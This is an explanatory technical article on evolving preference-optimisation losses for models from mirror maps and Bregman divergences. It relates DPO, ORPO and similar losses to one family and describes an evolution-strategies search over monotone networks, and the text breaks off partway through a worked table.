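# Evolving preference losses from mirror maps: method, results and transfer to language models

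## What are preference losses, and why would anyone search for them automatically?

A preference loss is a formula for training a model on pairs of outputs in which a judge has picked the better one. The loss assigns each pair a number that falls as the model comes to favour the better output, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. Researchers first worked on learning from preferences with simulated robots and Atari games. Today developers use preference losses mostly to adapt large language models that have already learned from bulk text. The best-known loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, and dozens of variants have followed.

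People derived nearly all of these variants by hand. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) instead defined a family of losses and automatically searched it for the ones that train the best models. The family is built from mirror maps, convex functions that set how a training method measures the distance between two versions of a model.

### Preference pairs and the judge

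A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action a system could take next. For a simulated robot, an action is a set of forces on the joints. For a language model, it is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An output τ is a whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory for the robot and a response for the language model. Its probability π(τ) is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so log π(τ) is the sum of their log probabilities. A preference pair holds two outputs from the same starting point, the chosen one τ_w (for "win") and the rejected one τ_l (for "lose").

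Most derivations assume a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a hidden reward r, and the judge picks τ_w over τ_l with probability

P(τ_w beats τ_l) = σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to choose either. If one output's reward is higher by 2, the judge has an 88% chance of choosing it, and if it is higher by 5, the chance is more than 99%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

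### Imitation and the route through a reward model

The simplest way to use a pair is to discard the rejected output and train the model to imitate the chosen one. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with the loss −log π(τ_w). Nothing in this loss directly lowers the probability of the rejected output. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a language model of 350 million parameters on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between assistant replies. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together, because the model was learning the general features of dialogue, which both kinds of reply share.

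Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does use the rejected outputs, at some expense. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. SFT comes first and yields the reference policy π_ref. Next, developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score, by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's choices. Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), looks for the policy that maximises

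expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β controls how strongly the difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, list three drawbacks of this approach: the reward and value networks may each be as large as the policy and compete with it for memory, training steps are slow because the policy must keep generating new outputs, and the settings take specialist skill to tune.

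### DPO and the margin

DPO aims at the same objective without the reward model and without the reinforcement learning. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the expression above has a known form:

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant, the same for every output from a given start, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z. Z is practically impossible to compute, but it appears in the rewards of both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. Put the policy in training in place of π*, take the negative logarithm of the judge's probability, and the result is the DPO loss:

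L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π(τ_w)/π_ref(τ_w)) − log(π(τ_l)/π_ref(τ_l)) ] )

The first log-ratio measures how much training has raised the chosen output's probability relative to the reference policy, and the second does the same for the rejected output. Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implied reward. The function −log σ penalises the policy when the chosen output's implied reward does not clearly exceed the rejected output's. The logarithms inside the brackets come from the KL divergence. A different measure of distance would replace them with a different function, and mirror maps provide a way to make that change.

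A shorter notation helps from here on. The margin is

Δ = log π(τ_w) − log π(τ_l),

so Δ = 0 means that the policy finds the two outputs equally likely, and a positive Δ means that it favours the chosen one. With Δ_ref for the same quantity under the reference policy, the DPO loss is −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)).

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out the gradient, the direction in which a pair moves the policy. Every pair pushes log π(τ_w) up and log π(τ_l) down, and the strength of the push is β times a weight, σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ)). If β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform (all outputs equally likely, so Δ_ref = 0), the weight is just σ(−Δ):

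| Margin Δ | Chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's | DPO loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 times | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | equal | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.13 | 0.12 |

DPO thus gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently gets wrong, and progressively less once the chosen output is the likelier one. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly as Δ grows, and at β = 0.1 and Δ = 2 it is still 0.45. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weighting important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. Reducing the weight in this way may not always be a good idea, and much of what the automatic search found is relevant to that question.

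The loss also depends only on the gap between the two outputs. It can therefore fall while the chosen output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. The lost probability then goes to outputs that are not in the data. Alfano and colleagues cite this as a known fault of DPO and a reason to run it for only a few passes over the data.

### ORPO and four relatives

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), the method of Hong and colleagues, removes the separate SFT stage and the reference policy. Its loss is

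L_ORPO = −log π(τ_w) − λ log σ( log odds(τ_w) − log odds(τ_l) ), with odds(τ) = π(τ)/(1 − π(τ)).

The first term is the SFT loss, which keeps the chosen output's probability from falling. The second is the preference term, which has the same log-sigmoid form as DPO's but uses odds instead of probability ratios. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Hong and colleagues kept it small, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, so that training mostly imitates the chosen output and mildly penalizes the rejected one.

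In the original, π(τ) is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), but Alfano and colleagues write the formula with the probability of the whole output. This makes a large difference for a language model. A typical token might have probability 0.5, which makes its odds twice its probability. A response of several hundred tokens has a probability so close to zero that its odds and probability are practically equal, and the preference term reduces to log σ(Δ).

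Four more losses recur in the comparisons, each written here as a quantity to minimise:

- Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), from Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, is −log σ(βΔ) − log π(τ_w), that is, DPO with a uniform reference policy plus an SFT term.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, is −log σ(β[log π(τ_w)/n_w − log π(τ_l)/n_l] − γ), where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the outputs and γ is a lead that the chosen output has to reach before the weight drops below one half.
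- SLiC-HF, from Zhao and colleagues, is max(0, δ − Δ) − λ log π(τ_w) in the form that later comparisons use; its preference term stops dead once Δ exceeds δ.
- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, is (Δ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β))², which pulls the margin towards a fixed target and pulls it back if it overshoots.

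These formulas differ in whether they include an SFT term, need a reference policy or divide by length. Otherwise, they differ only in the shape of one curve. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write DPO, IPO and the preference term of SLiC-HF as logistic, squared and hinge functions of the same expression, β(Δ − Δ_ref). If choosing a loss comes down to choosing a curve, a computer can search for losses by varying the curve.

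### Noisy and mixed-quality data

The shape of the curve matters most when the data are poor, and two kinds of data defect recur in the work on searched losses.

In noisy data, each label is flipped with probability ε, so that the output marked as chosen is the one the judge rejected. An annotator can cause this by clicking on the wrong reply or missing an error in a fluent one. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in popular preference datasets such as HH-RLHF are noise.

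The table above shows why flipped labels hurt DPO. Suppose that one pair in ten has a flipped label, that the pairs are otherwise alike, and that the policy favours the truly better output by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair has Δ = 2 and weight 0.12, while a flipped pair has Δ = −2 and weight 0.88. The nine correct pairs raise the margin with a combined weight of 1.07 and the flipped pair lowers it with a weight of 0.88, so the margin has nearly stopped growing. It stops altogether at about 2.2. An SFT term gives every pair the same weight, so the flipped pair counts for only one tenth of the total.

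In mixed-quality data, the labels may all be right, but the outputs come from sources of uneven skill. Alfano and colleagues build such data by drawing each of the two outputs in a pair at random from a good policy or a poor one. About half of the pairs then compare good with poor, a quarter compare two good outputs, and a quarter compare two poor ones. An SFT term imitates the chosen output even when both are poor and it is only the less bad of the two. When both are good, the preference term lowers the probability of a rejected output that is worth keeping.

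Language-model datasets often include preference pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad. The summarisation set that Zhao and colleagues used has 64,000 human preferences between summaries written by several models, so a pair can contain two strong summaries or two weak ones. Xu and colleagues collected translations of each sentence from three sources (GPT-4, a smaller translation model called ALMA, and human translators), paired the best- and worst-scoring versions, and warned that even the rejected one may be of high quality.

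### Why search, and how

One reason to automate the design of preference losses is that the existing ones are hard to compare. Researchers report results on different base models, data and tests, and Meng and colleagues found that all the offline methods, including DPO, need careful tuning to perform at their best. A fair comparison therefore requires many training runs per method. With open-ended text, it is also hard to judge which of two responses is better.

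Rankings of preference losses are unstable, as the most extensive recent comparison shows. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained language models with DPO and 19 variants under identical conditions, five runs each, and tested them on grade-school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. ORPO's lead of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, partly because DPO's own score varied by more than 2 points from run to run. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, but it ranked first of five methods in a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain over DPO from IPO, CPO, ORPO or a fourth variant in a smaller test on generating product reviews.

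Such results have two possible explanations. The choice of loss may hardly matter, in which case a search for better losses has little to find. Or people may have tried too narrow a set of losses. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* that hand-made losses are limited by human creativity and leave most of the possible formulas untried. Li's experiments favour the first explanation, but they cover one family of models and mainly one kind of task, and people designed all the variants tested.

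The potential gain from a better preference loss is also smaller than it was in 2023. Preference losses are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF with PPO is online and scores new outputs during training. Li found that an online method scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and put the effect of the loss function at about one point. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Alfano and colleagues call online RLHF the industry standard and describe offline losses as the simpler and less resource-intensive option.

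Alfano and colleagues make losses easier to compare by returning to simulated robots, where training takes little compute and the simulator supplies the true reward. They design the loss through meta-learning, using one loop inside another. The inner loop trains a policy from start to finish with one candidate loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. The outer loop measures how much true reward the trained policy earns, changes the loss in the direction that seems to help, and runs the inner loop again. The outer loop uses the policy's reward because comparing the loss values themselves would favor a formula that always returned zero.

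That arrangement lets the search fit a loss to a particular defect in the data. The inner loop trains the policy only on the flawed pairs, including those with flipped labels, but the outer loop scores it on the real task, so the search favors losses that work well despite bad labels. The search takes a lot of compute because every trial of a loss is a complete training run, and differentiating through all the steps of such a run is impractical. Alfano and colleagues instead use evolution strategies, which estimate the direction of improvement from the scores of many randomly altered copies of the loss. The method also needs a trustworthy score for the finished policy. A simulator provides one for a walking robot, but for a chatbot the nearest equivalent is a rating from another model.

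## How does a mirror map define a preference loss?

Alfano and colleagues replace the KL penalty that produces the logarithms in DPO's loss with a more general penalty from mirror descent, an optimisation method that Nemirovski and Yudin described in 1983. Each choice of this penalty leads to a different loss.

### Mirror maps, potentials and Bregman divergences

A mirror map h assigns a single number to a policy π, which is a probability distribution over a set of actions. The map must be strictly convex and continuously differentiable, and its slope must become infinite at the edge of its domain. Its gradient ∇h(π), a list with one real number per action, must also take every possible value exactly once, so it works as a second set of coordinates for π. Mirror descent converts a policy into these coordinates, takes a step there, and converts the result back.

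A general mirror map depends on the whole distribution at once, which makes it hard to search over when there are many actions. Alfano and colleagues therefore use only maps built from a function of one variable, following a definition by Krichene and colleagues from 2015. An ω-potential φ is an increasing function from an interval (−∞, u) to (ω, +∞), where ω ≤ 0. It is smooth and so is its inverse. It approaches ω at the left end of the interval and grows without limit at the right end, and the integral of φ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 has to be finite. The mirror map is then

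h(π) = Σ_a ∫₁^π(a) φ⁻¹(x) dx.

Differentiating the mirror map with respect to π(a) undoes the integral and leaves φ⁻¹(π(a)). So φ⁻¹ converts a probability into its mirror coordinate, and φ converts it back. Because φ acts on each action separately, the same φ works for action sets of any size. A loss found on a robot can therefore be tried on a language model.

Every mirror map has a Bregman divergence, which measures how far π is from another distribution π′:

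D_h(π, π′) = h(π) − h(π′) − ⟨∇h(π′), π − π′⟩.

The angle brackets denote the sum, over all actions, of each gradient component times the change in that action's probability. The divergence is the height of h at π above the tangent to h at π′. Because h is strictly convex, the divergence is positive unless the two distributions are the same.

The first example is the potential φ(x) = e^(x−1), whose inverse is log x + 1. Integrating this inverse gives the negative entropy, h(π) = Σ π(a) log π(a), and the divergence simplifies to the KL divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)). The potential φ(x) = e^x gives the same divergence because it changes h only by a constant when the probabilities sum to one.

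The second standard case is the squared norm, h(π) = Σ π(a)². Its gradient has components 2π(a), so φ⁻¹(x) = 2x and φ(x) = x/2, and the divergence is the squared distance Σ (π(a) − π′(a))². Alfano and colleagues give φ(x) = 2x for this case in their appendix but then use 2x as φ⁻¹ in the integral, which swaps the function and its inverse. With φ(x) = 2x, the divergence would be a quarter of the squared distance. The error doesn't affect the method, because the constant factor can be included in β.

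Two actions are enough to compare the measures. Suppose that a policy moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.59, 0.41). The negative entropy rises from −0.6931 to −0.6769. The gradient at the starting point has two equal components, so the bracket term is zero, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.0163. The squared norm rises from 0.5 to 0.5162, which makes the squared distance 0.0162. The two measures nearly agree here, but they come apart when the same shift of 0.09 happens close to zero:

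| From π′ | To π | KL divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.59, 0.41) | 0.0163 | 0.0162 |
| (0.10, 0.90) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.0713 | 0.0162 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.1445 | 0.0162 |

Squared distance depends only on the size of the shift. The KL divergence gives a larger penalty for changing a small probability, and the largest for making an unlikely action common. The two penalties therefore allow large policy changes in different places, which is why a mirror map is said to set the geometry of the updates.

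### From the penalty to an implied reward

With a Bregman divergence as the penalty, the objective is to maximise

expected reward − β · D_h(π, π_ref).

To solve it, fix a starting point and treat the policy as one distribution over all the outputs that can follow. The unknowns are the probabilities π(τ), which have to sum to one and cannot be negative. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with constraints, attach a multiplier λ to the sum and a multiplier α(τ) ≥ 0 to each non-negativity constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero gives

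r(τ) − βφ⁻¹(π(τ)) + βφ⁻¹(π_ref(τ)) − λ + α(τ) = 0.

The reward comes from the first part of the objective, and the two φ⁻¹ terms come from differentiating the divergence. A further condition, complementary slackness, requires α(τ)π(τ) = 0, so α(τ) can differ from zero only for an output that the policy never produces. If the optimal policy π* gives every output some probability, all the α(τ) vanish, and rearranging gives the central theorem of Alfano and colleagues:

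r(τ) = β[φ⁻¹(π*(τ)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ))] + c,

where c = λ is the same for every output from a given start. (The appendix restates the theorem without β, though its proof keeps it.) With φ = e^x, φ⁻¹ is the logarithm and the formula becomes the one that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO.

Solving the formula for π* gives π*(τ) = φ(φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ)) + (r(τ) − c)/β), which is a single step of mirror descent. The step converts the reference policy into mirror coordinates, adds the scaled reward, and converts back, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

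The theorem requires a 0-potential (an ω-potential with ω = 0) so that the optimal policy gives every output some probability, as long as the reference policy does. For such a potential, the mirror coordinate φ⁻¹(x) falls to −∞ as the probability x approaches zero. If a policy gave an output zero probability, the objective would improve infinitely fast as that probability was raised from zero, so the policy could not be optimal.

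The squared norm doesn't have this safeguard, because its φ⁻¹(x) = 2x is 0 at x = 0. Suppose two outputs have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.25. If probabilities could be negative, the optimality condition would require the two to differ by 2. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the optimum is (1, 0). This policy implies a reward difference of 0.25 × 2 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, although the true difference is 1. A true difference of 10 would produce the same policy and the same implied difference. Under the KL penalty, the optimum is (0.982, 0.018), and 0.25 × log(0.982/0.018) recovers the true difference of 1.

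This problem matters less in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (Alfano, Towers and colleagues, 2024) computes a policy from estimates of how good each action is, and sets any negative values from the potential to zero. A preference loss has to recover a reward from the policy's probabilities, which is impossible for a probability that has been set to zero this way.

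### The outer function

Subtracting the rewards of the two outputs in a pair removes c, as in DPO. Put the policy in training in place of π*, and the implied reward difference is

R = β[φ⁻¹(π(τ_w)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(τ_l)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ_l))].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the next step would be to maximise log σ(R), as the first version of the paper, *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, does. In the later version, Alfano and colleagues maximise g(R), where the outer function g can be any increasing function.

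They justify this with an argument from Tang and colleagues, who treat learning from preferences as a classification problem. The sign of R is a prediction of which output the judge prefers. Counting the wrong predictions gives a measure that gradients cannot improve, so one minimises a smoother substitute f(R) instead, with f = −g. Suppose the judge prefers the first output with probability p > 1/2. Changing the prediction from −R to R, for some positive R, then changes the expected substitute loss by

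(2p − 1)(f(R) − f(−R)),

which is negative whenever f is decreasing. The best prediction therefore has the right sign.

The argument guarantees less than the Bradley-Terry derivation does. With g = log σ, the best R for a pair is log(p/(1 − p)), so its size shows how strongly the judge prefers one output. With another g, only the sign of R is guaranteed to be right. There may also be no best R. If g is a straight line and p > 1/2, a larger R is always better, so something else, such as an SFT term or a limit on the number of training steps, has to stop R from growing. For a general g, the theorem still explains how R depends on the policy, but R no longer estimates the judge's reward on its original scale.

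### Two-step and one-step MPO

Alfano and colleagues call the resulting family Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO), an abbreviation that unrelated methods also use. Two-step MPO first trains the policy by SFT to get π_ref, and then minimises

L_two-step = −g(R).

With φ = e^x and g = log σ this is the DPO loss, term for term.

One-step MPO has no separate SFT stage. It makes π_ref uniform, so that φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ_w)) and φ⁻¹(π_ref(τ_l)) are equal and cancel, and it adds a term for imitation:

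L_one-step = −ψ(π(τ_w)) − λ g( φ⁻¹(π(τ_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(τ_l)) ).

Here ψ is an increasing function that sets the form of the SFT term, and λ is a weight, as in ORPO. The loss has no separate β because rescaling φ⁻¹ has the same effect. With ψ(x) = log x, g = log σ and φ⁻¹(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), the inner difference becomes the difference in log odds, and the result is the ORPO loss.

The derivation supports only part of this formula. Alfano and colleagues add the SFT term by analogy with ORPO and do not derive it from the objective. That term is meant to keep the policy close to good behaviour, which the penalty does not do. When the reference is uniform, the divergence equals h(π) plus a constant, as the first row of the numerical example showed, so the penalty pulls the policy towards spreading its probability evenly. They describe this as a form of entropy regularisation. The construction only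 needs ψ to be increasing. They also call ψ an ω-potential, but the logarithm is the inverse of a potential and doesn't meet the definition.

Several of the other hand-made losses fit the same template, up to constant factors:

| Loss | φ⁻¹(x) | g(R) | ψ(x) | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log x | log σ(R) | none | SFT policy |
| IPO | log x | −(R − 1/2)² | none | SFT policy |
| CPO | β log x | log σ(R) | log x | uniform |
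| SLiC-HF | log x | −max(0, δ − R) | log x | uniform |
| ORPO | log(x/(1 − x)) | log σ(R) | log x | uniform |

IPO is a borderline case because its g rises until R reaches 1/2 and then falls. The sign argument still works, since (R − 1/2)² is smaller than (−R − 1/2)² for every positive R. But a search restricted to increasing functions could not find IPO or any other loss that reduces the margin once it exceeds a target.

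What stands out in the table is how little people have varied φ⁻¹. Four of the five losses use the logarithm, and ORPO uses a close relative. The gradient shows what a different choice would do. The loss −g(R) pushes log π(τ_w) up with strength β g′(R) w(π(τ_w)) and pushes log π(τ_l) down with strength β g′(R) w(π(τ_l)), where

w(x) = x · (φ⁻¹)′(x).

The outer function thus weights each pair according to how well the policy already separates its two outputs. The potential adjusts the gradient for each output separately, according to how likely that output is. DPO uses the logarithm, for which w(x) is always 1, so its gradient has the same magnitude for both log-probabilities.

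For contrast, consider φ⁻¹(x) = −1/√x. It is the inverse of a proper 0-potential, φ(y) = 1/y² for negative y, and its mirror map is a version of what physicists call the Tsallis entropy. The strengths compare as follows:

| Probability x | w for log x | w for log(x/(1 − x)) | w for −1/√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1.000001 | 500 |

With −1/√x, if the chosen output has probability 0.04 and the rejected output has probability 0.01, the loss pushes the rejected output down twice as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. ORPO's potential adds force only for outputs that are already likely under the policy.

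### Does ORPO meet the definition?

Strictly speaking, ORPO's log(x/(1 − x)) does not come from an ω-potential. Its inverse is the sigmoid σ, which never exceeds 1, whereas an ω-potential has to grow without limit. The mismatch is worth checking because ORPO is one of the two losses the framework is meant to generalise.

The theorem survives it. The proof needs φ⁻¹ to fall to −∞ at zero, and log(x/(1 − x)) does. It also needs some value of c that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the general theory, the unlimited growth of φ helps to guarantee that such a value exists. For the sigmoid, a very negative c pushes every probability towards 1, so that with two or more outputs their sum exceeds one, while a very large c pushes the sum towards zero. Somewhere in between it equals one. The mirror map itself is also well behaved. Integrating gives

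h(π) = Σ [π(τ) log π(τ) + (1 − π(τ)) log(1 − π(τ))],

which is strictly convex and infinitely steep at both 0 and 1. The definition of a potential is simply narrower than it has to be, since it provides for values above 1 that no probability takes. Alfano, Towers and colleagues also go beyond it: for their larger reinforcement-learning tasks they use a piecewise-linear potential that runs from 0 to 1 and stops.

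### From single actions to whole trajectories

A harder problem arises because outputs consist of many steps. The definitions above describe a mirror map over the actions available at one step, whereas the proof differentiates with respect to π(τ), the probability of a whole trajectory. This difference does not matter for the KL divergence. The logarithm turns the product of step probabilities into a sum, so the KL divergence between two policies over whole outputs equals the expected total of the divergences at each step. Apart from rescaling, no other potential gives such a sum. For example, under φ⁻¹(x) = −1/√x, two steps with probability 0.01 each have coordinates of −10, which add up to −20, but the trajectory has probability 0.0001 and a coordinate of −100.

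The gap widens quickly with length. A response of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −693, which is easy to compute with. Its coordinate under −1/√x is about −10¹⁵⁰, and the gradient is of the same order. This happens because w is constant only for the logarithm. For any other potential, the push on an output depends on its probability, and the probabilities of long outputs differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A potential that departs from the logarithm therefore needs its input rescaled before it can be used for training.

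Alfano and colleagues state no rule for such rescaling, but their plots hint at one. The plots show the gradients of several losses for robot trajectories 1,000 steps long, with axes for the "logits" of the chosen and rejected trajectories that run from about −14 to −8. If these were log-probabilities of whole trajectories, the average value per step would have to lie between 0.986 and 0.992. That would be an odd coincidence, because the robot's actions are continuous and its policy gives each one a probability density, which can be far below or above 1. The axes seem more likely to show log-densities averaged over the steps, but the paper does not confirm this.

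Averaging is compatible with the theorem if all trajectories have the same length. Taking the geometric mean over n steps replaces x with x^(1/n), and φ⁻¹(x^(1/n)) is another increasing function of x, so the loss stays in the family. SimPO also fits when the lengths are equal, with φ⁻¹(x) = (β/n) log x and g(R) = log σ(R − γ). But language model responses vary in length, so each length has its own φ⁻¹, and a single mirror map can't produce all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the original ORPO, which averages over tokens, although it does cover the version that uses whole-output probabilities.

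In the plotted range, as with long responses, ORPO's odds are practically equal to probabilities, because log x and log(x/(1 − x)) differ by less than 0.0004. Any difference between ORPO and DPO in the robot experiments must then come from the SFT term, the reference policy and the settings. With continuous actions, a density above 1 would make the odds negative and their logarithm undefined. For this reason, the neural networks that represent φ⁻¹ in the search clip the input of their log-odds component to the range from 0 to 1.

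The proof also assumes that the optimiser can freely set the probabilities of trajectories, provided that they sum to one. A language model can in principle do this, because the probability of each token may depend on all the text before it. A robot policy of the kind used here depends only on the current state, so it may be unable to reach the exact optimum that the theorem describes. If the same action can lead by chance to different states, the product of action probabilities also omits part of the trajectory's true probability. Text generation doesn't have this problem, because adding a token to a text always has the same result.

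### The relation to f-divergences

Before MPO, Wang and colleagues had generalised DPO in a different way. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the KL divergence with an f-divergence,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(τ) f(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)),

where f is a convex function. The same optimality argument leads to an implied reward of β f′(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) plus a constant. It depends only on the ratio between the new probability and the old one, whereas in MPO the implied reward is a difference between two transformed probabilities.

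Suppose one output goes from probability 0.001 to 0.002 and another from 0.4 to 0.8. Every f-divergence assigns them the same implied reward because both probabilities doubled, but a Bregman divergence can assign them different rewards. With φ⁻¹(x) = −1/√x and β = 1, the first output gets 9.26 and the second 0.46. With φ⁻¹(x) = log x, both get log 2, or 0.69, because log a − log b = log(a/b). This choice corresponds to the KL divergence, which Alfano and colleagues note is the only divergence that belongs to both classes.

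Alfano and colleagues chose Bregman divergences for two-step MPO partly because Wang and colleagues had already tried a range of f-divergences and found that the KL divergence usually gave the best alignment. But Alfano and colleagues also mention work by Huang and colleagues, who identified an f-divergence that makes f-DPO robust to over-optimisation, the tendency of a policy to exploit errors in what it has learned about the reward.

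For one-step MPO, the choice between a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence makes no difference in theory. If the reference is uniform over N possible outputs, then π(τ)/π_ref(τ) = Nπ(τ), so the implied reward φ⁻¹(Nπ(τ)) is again an increasing function of π(τ) alone. The two classes of divergence can therefore produce the same losses when the reference is uniform, which is why Alfano and colleagues regard their one-step search as covering both.

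The equivalence assumes that the search can represent every increasing function. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. With N this large, a function that is simple in terms of Nπ(τ) can be very hard for a small network to express in terms of π(τ). The logarithm is again an exception, because log(Nπ(τ)) differs from log π(τ) only by a constant, which cancels within the pair.

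## How do evolution strategies search the family?

Searching the MPO family by computer requires describing each loss with a finite list of numbers. Alfano and colleagues represent each of g, ψ and φ⁻¹ with a small neural network, and the weights of these networks form the list, ζ. Evolution strategies then adjust ζ so that policies trained with the resulting loss earn more reward.

### Networks that can only increase

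The theory needs all three functions to be increasing, but an ordinary neural network can rise in one place and fall in another. If φ⁻¹ fell over some range of probabilities, a policy in that range could reduce its loss by making the chosen output less likely. Alfano and colleagues rule this out through the design of the networks. Each network takes a number x and returns

N(x) = Σ_j v_j a_j(w_j x + b_j),

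a sum over 126 hidden units. Unit j multiplies x by a weight w_j, adds an offset b_j (which may be zero), applies a fixed curve a_j called an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second weight v_j. The weights w_j and v_j can't be negative, and none of the activation functions ever decreases.

These two conditions are enough to ensure that N never decreases. If y is larger than x, then w_j y + b_j is at least as large as w_j x + b_j. Applying a_j and multiplying by v_j both keep that order. Each term of N(y) is therefore at least as large as the matching term of N(x), so N(y) is at least as large as N(x). This holds for any weights the search tries.

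Most neural networks use one activation function throughout. These use nine, with 14 units for each, so that a small network can produce many different curves (x₊ stands for the larger of x and 0):

| Activation function | Shape |
|---|---|
| x | straight line |
| (x₊)², x³ | steepen as x moves up from zero |
| √(x₊), ∛(x₊) | flatten as x moves up from zero |
| log(x₊) | the φ⁻¹ of DPO |
| eˣ | steepens fastest |
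| tanh x | levels off at both ends |
| log(c/(1 − c)), where c is x clipped to between 0 and 1 | the φ⁻¹ of ORPO |

The network design comes from earlier reinforcement-learning work by Alfano, Towers and colleagues, which also used 126 units but only six activation functions. The straight-line, tanh and log-odds functions are new.

Some of these functions are flat in places. For example, (x₊)² is zero for every negative x. A network is therefore guaranteed only never to decrease, and it can stay constant over a whole range. Unlike the hand-made losses, an evolved g can be flat for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round, so that the preference term ignores them.

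To keep known losses in the search space, Alfano and colleagues add a · log x to the network output for ψ and b · log(x/(1 − x)) to the output for φ⁻¹, with a and b nonnegative. When a = b = 1 and every network weight is zero, these are ORPO's two functions. A single logarithm unit is enough for DPO's φ⁻¹, because log(wx) = log w + log x and the constant log w cancels within the pair. The search space therefore contains both losses when g is the log-sigmoid.

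The choice of activation functions also limits what the search can find. Among units without an offset, only the logarithm and the log-odds fall without limit as a probability x approaches zero, and both fall at the same rate. So no combination of these units can reproduce a potential like −1/√x close to zero. The other units also have little effect there. At x = 0.0003, a value within the range of the plotted robot trajectories, a cube-root unit changes the push on an output about 45 times less than a logarithm unit with the same weights. If a search over φ⁻¹ ends at a logarithm, the network design may be part of the reason.

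In one variant, the loss can also change during training. Each unit receives a second input, x · n/N, where n is the current epoch (pass over the data) and N is the total number of epochs. With weight w on the first input, x, and w′ on the second, the weighted sum is x(w + w′n/N). Alfano and colleagues allow w′ to be negative but no lower than −w, so w + w′n/N is never negative and the function still cannot decrease in x.

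### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let F(ζ) be the expected true reward of a policy after training with the loss that ζ describes. The search needs the gradient of F, that is, how the reward would respond to a small change in each number in ζ. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called OpenAI-ES that estimates such gradients from scores alone. They used it to train policies for walking robots and Atari games. Alfano and colleagues apply it one level up, to the parameters of a loss:

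∇F(ζ) ≈ average over ε of (ε/2σ) · [F̂(ζ + σε) − F̂(ζ − σε)].

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbation, and F̂ is a measured estimate of F. Each ε produces two altered copies of the loss, with parameters ζ + σε and ζ − σε, which form an antithetic pair. If the first copy scores higher, the formula moves ζ towards it in proportion to the difference in scores.

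An example with one parameter shows how the estimate works. Suppose that the reward is F(ζ) = 3000 − 1000(ζ − 1)², which is highest at ζ = 1. The search is at ζ = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1000, and it uses σ = 0.1. Three random draws give:

| ε | F(ζ + σε) | F(ζ − σε) | Estimate from the pair | Estimate from the first score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2797.5 | 2697.5 | 250 | 13,988 |
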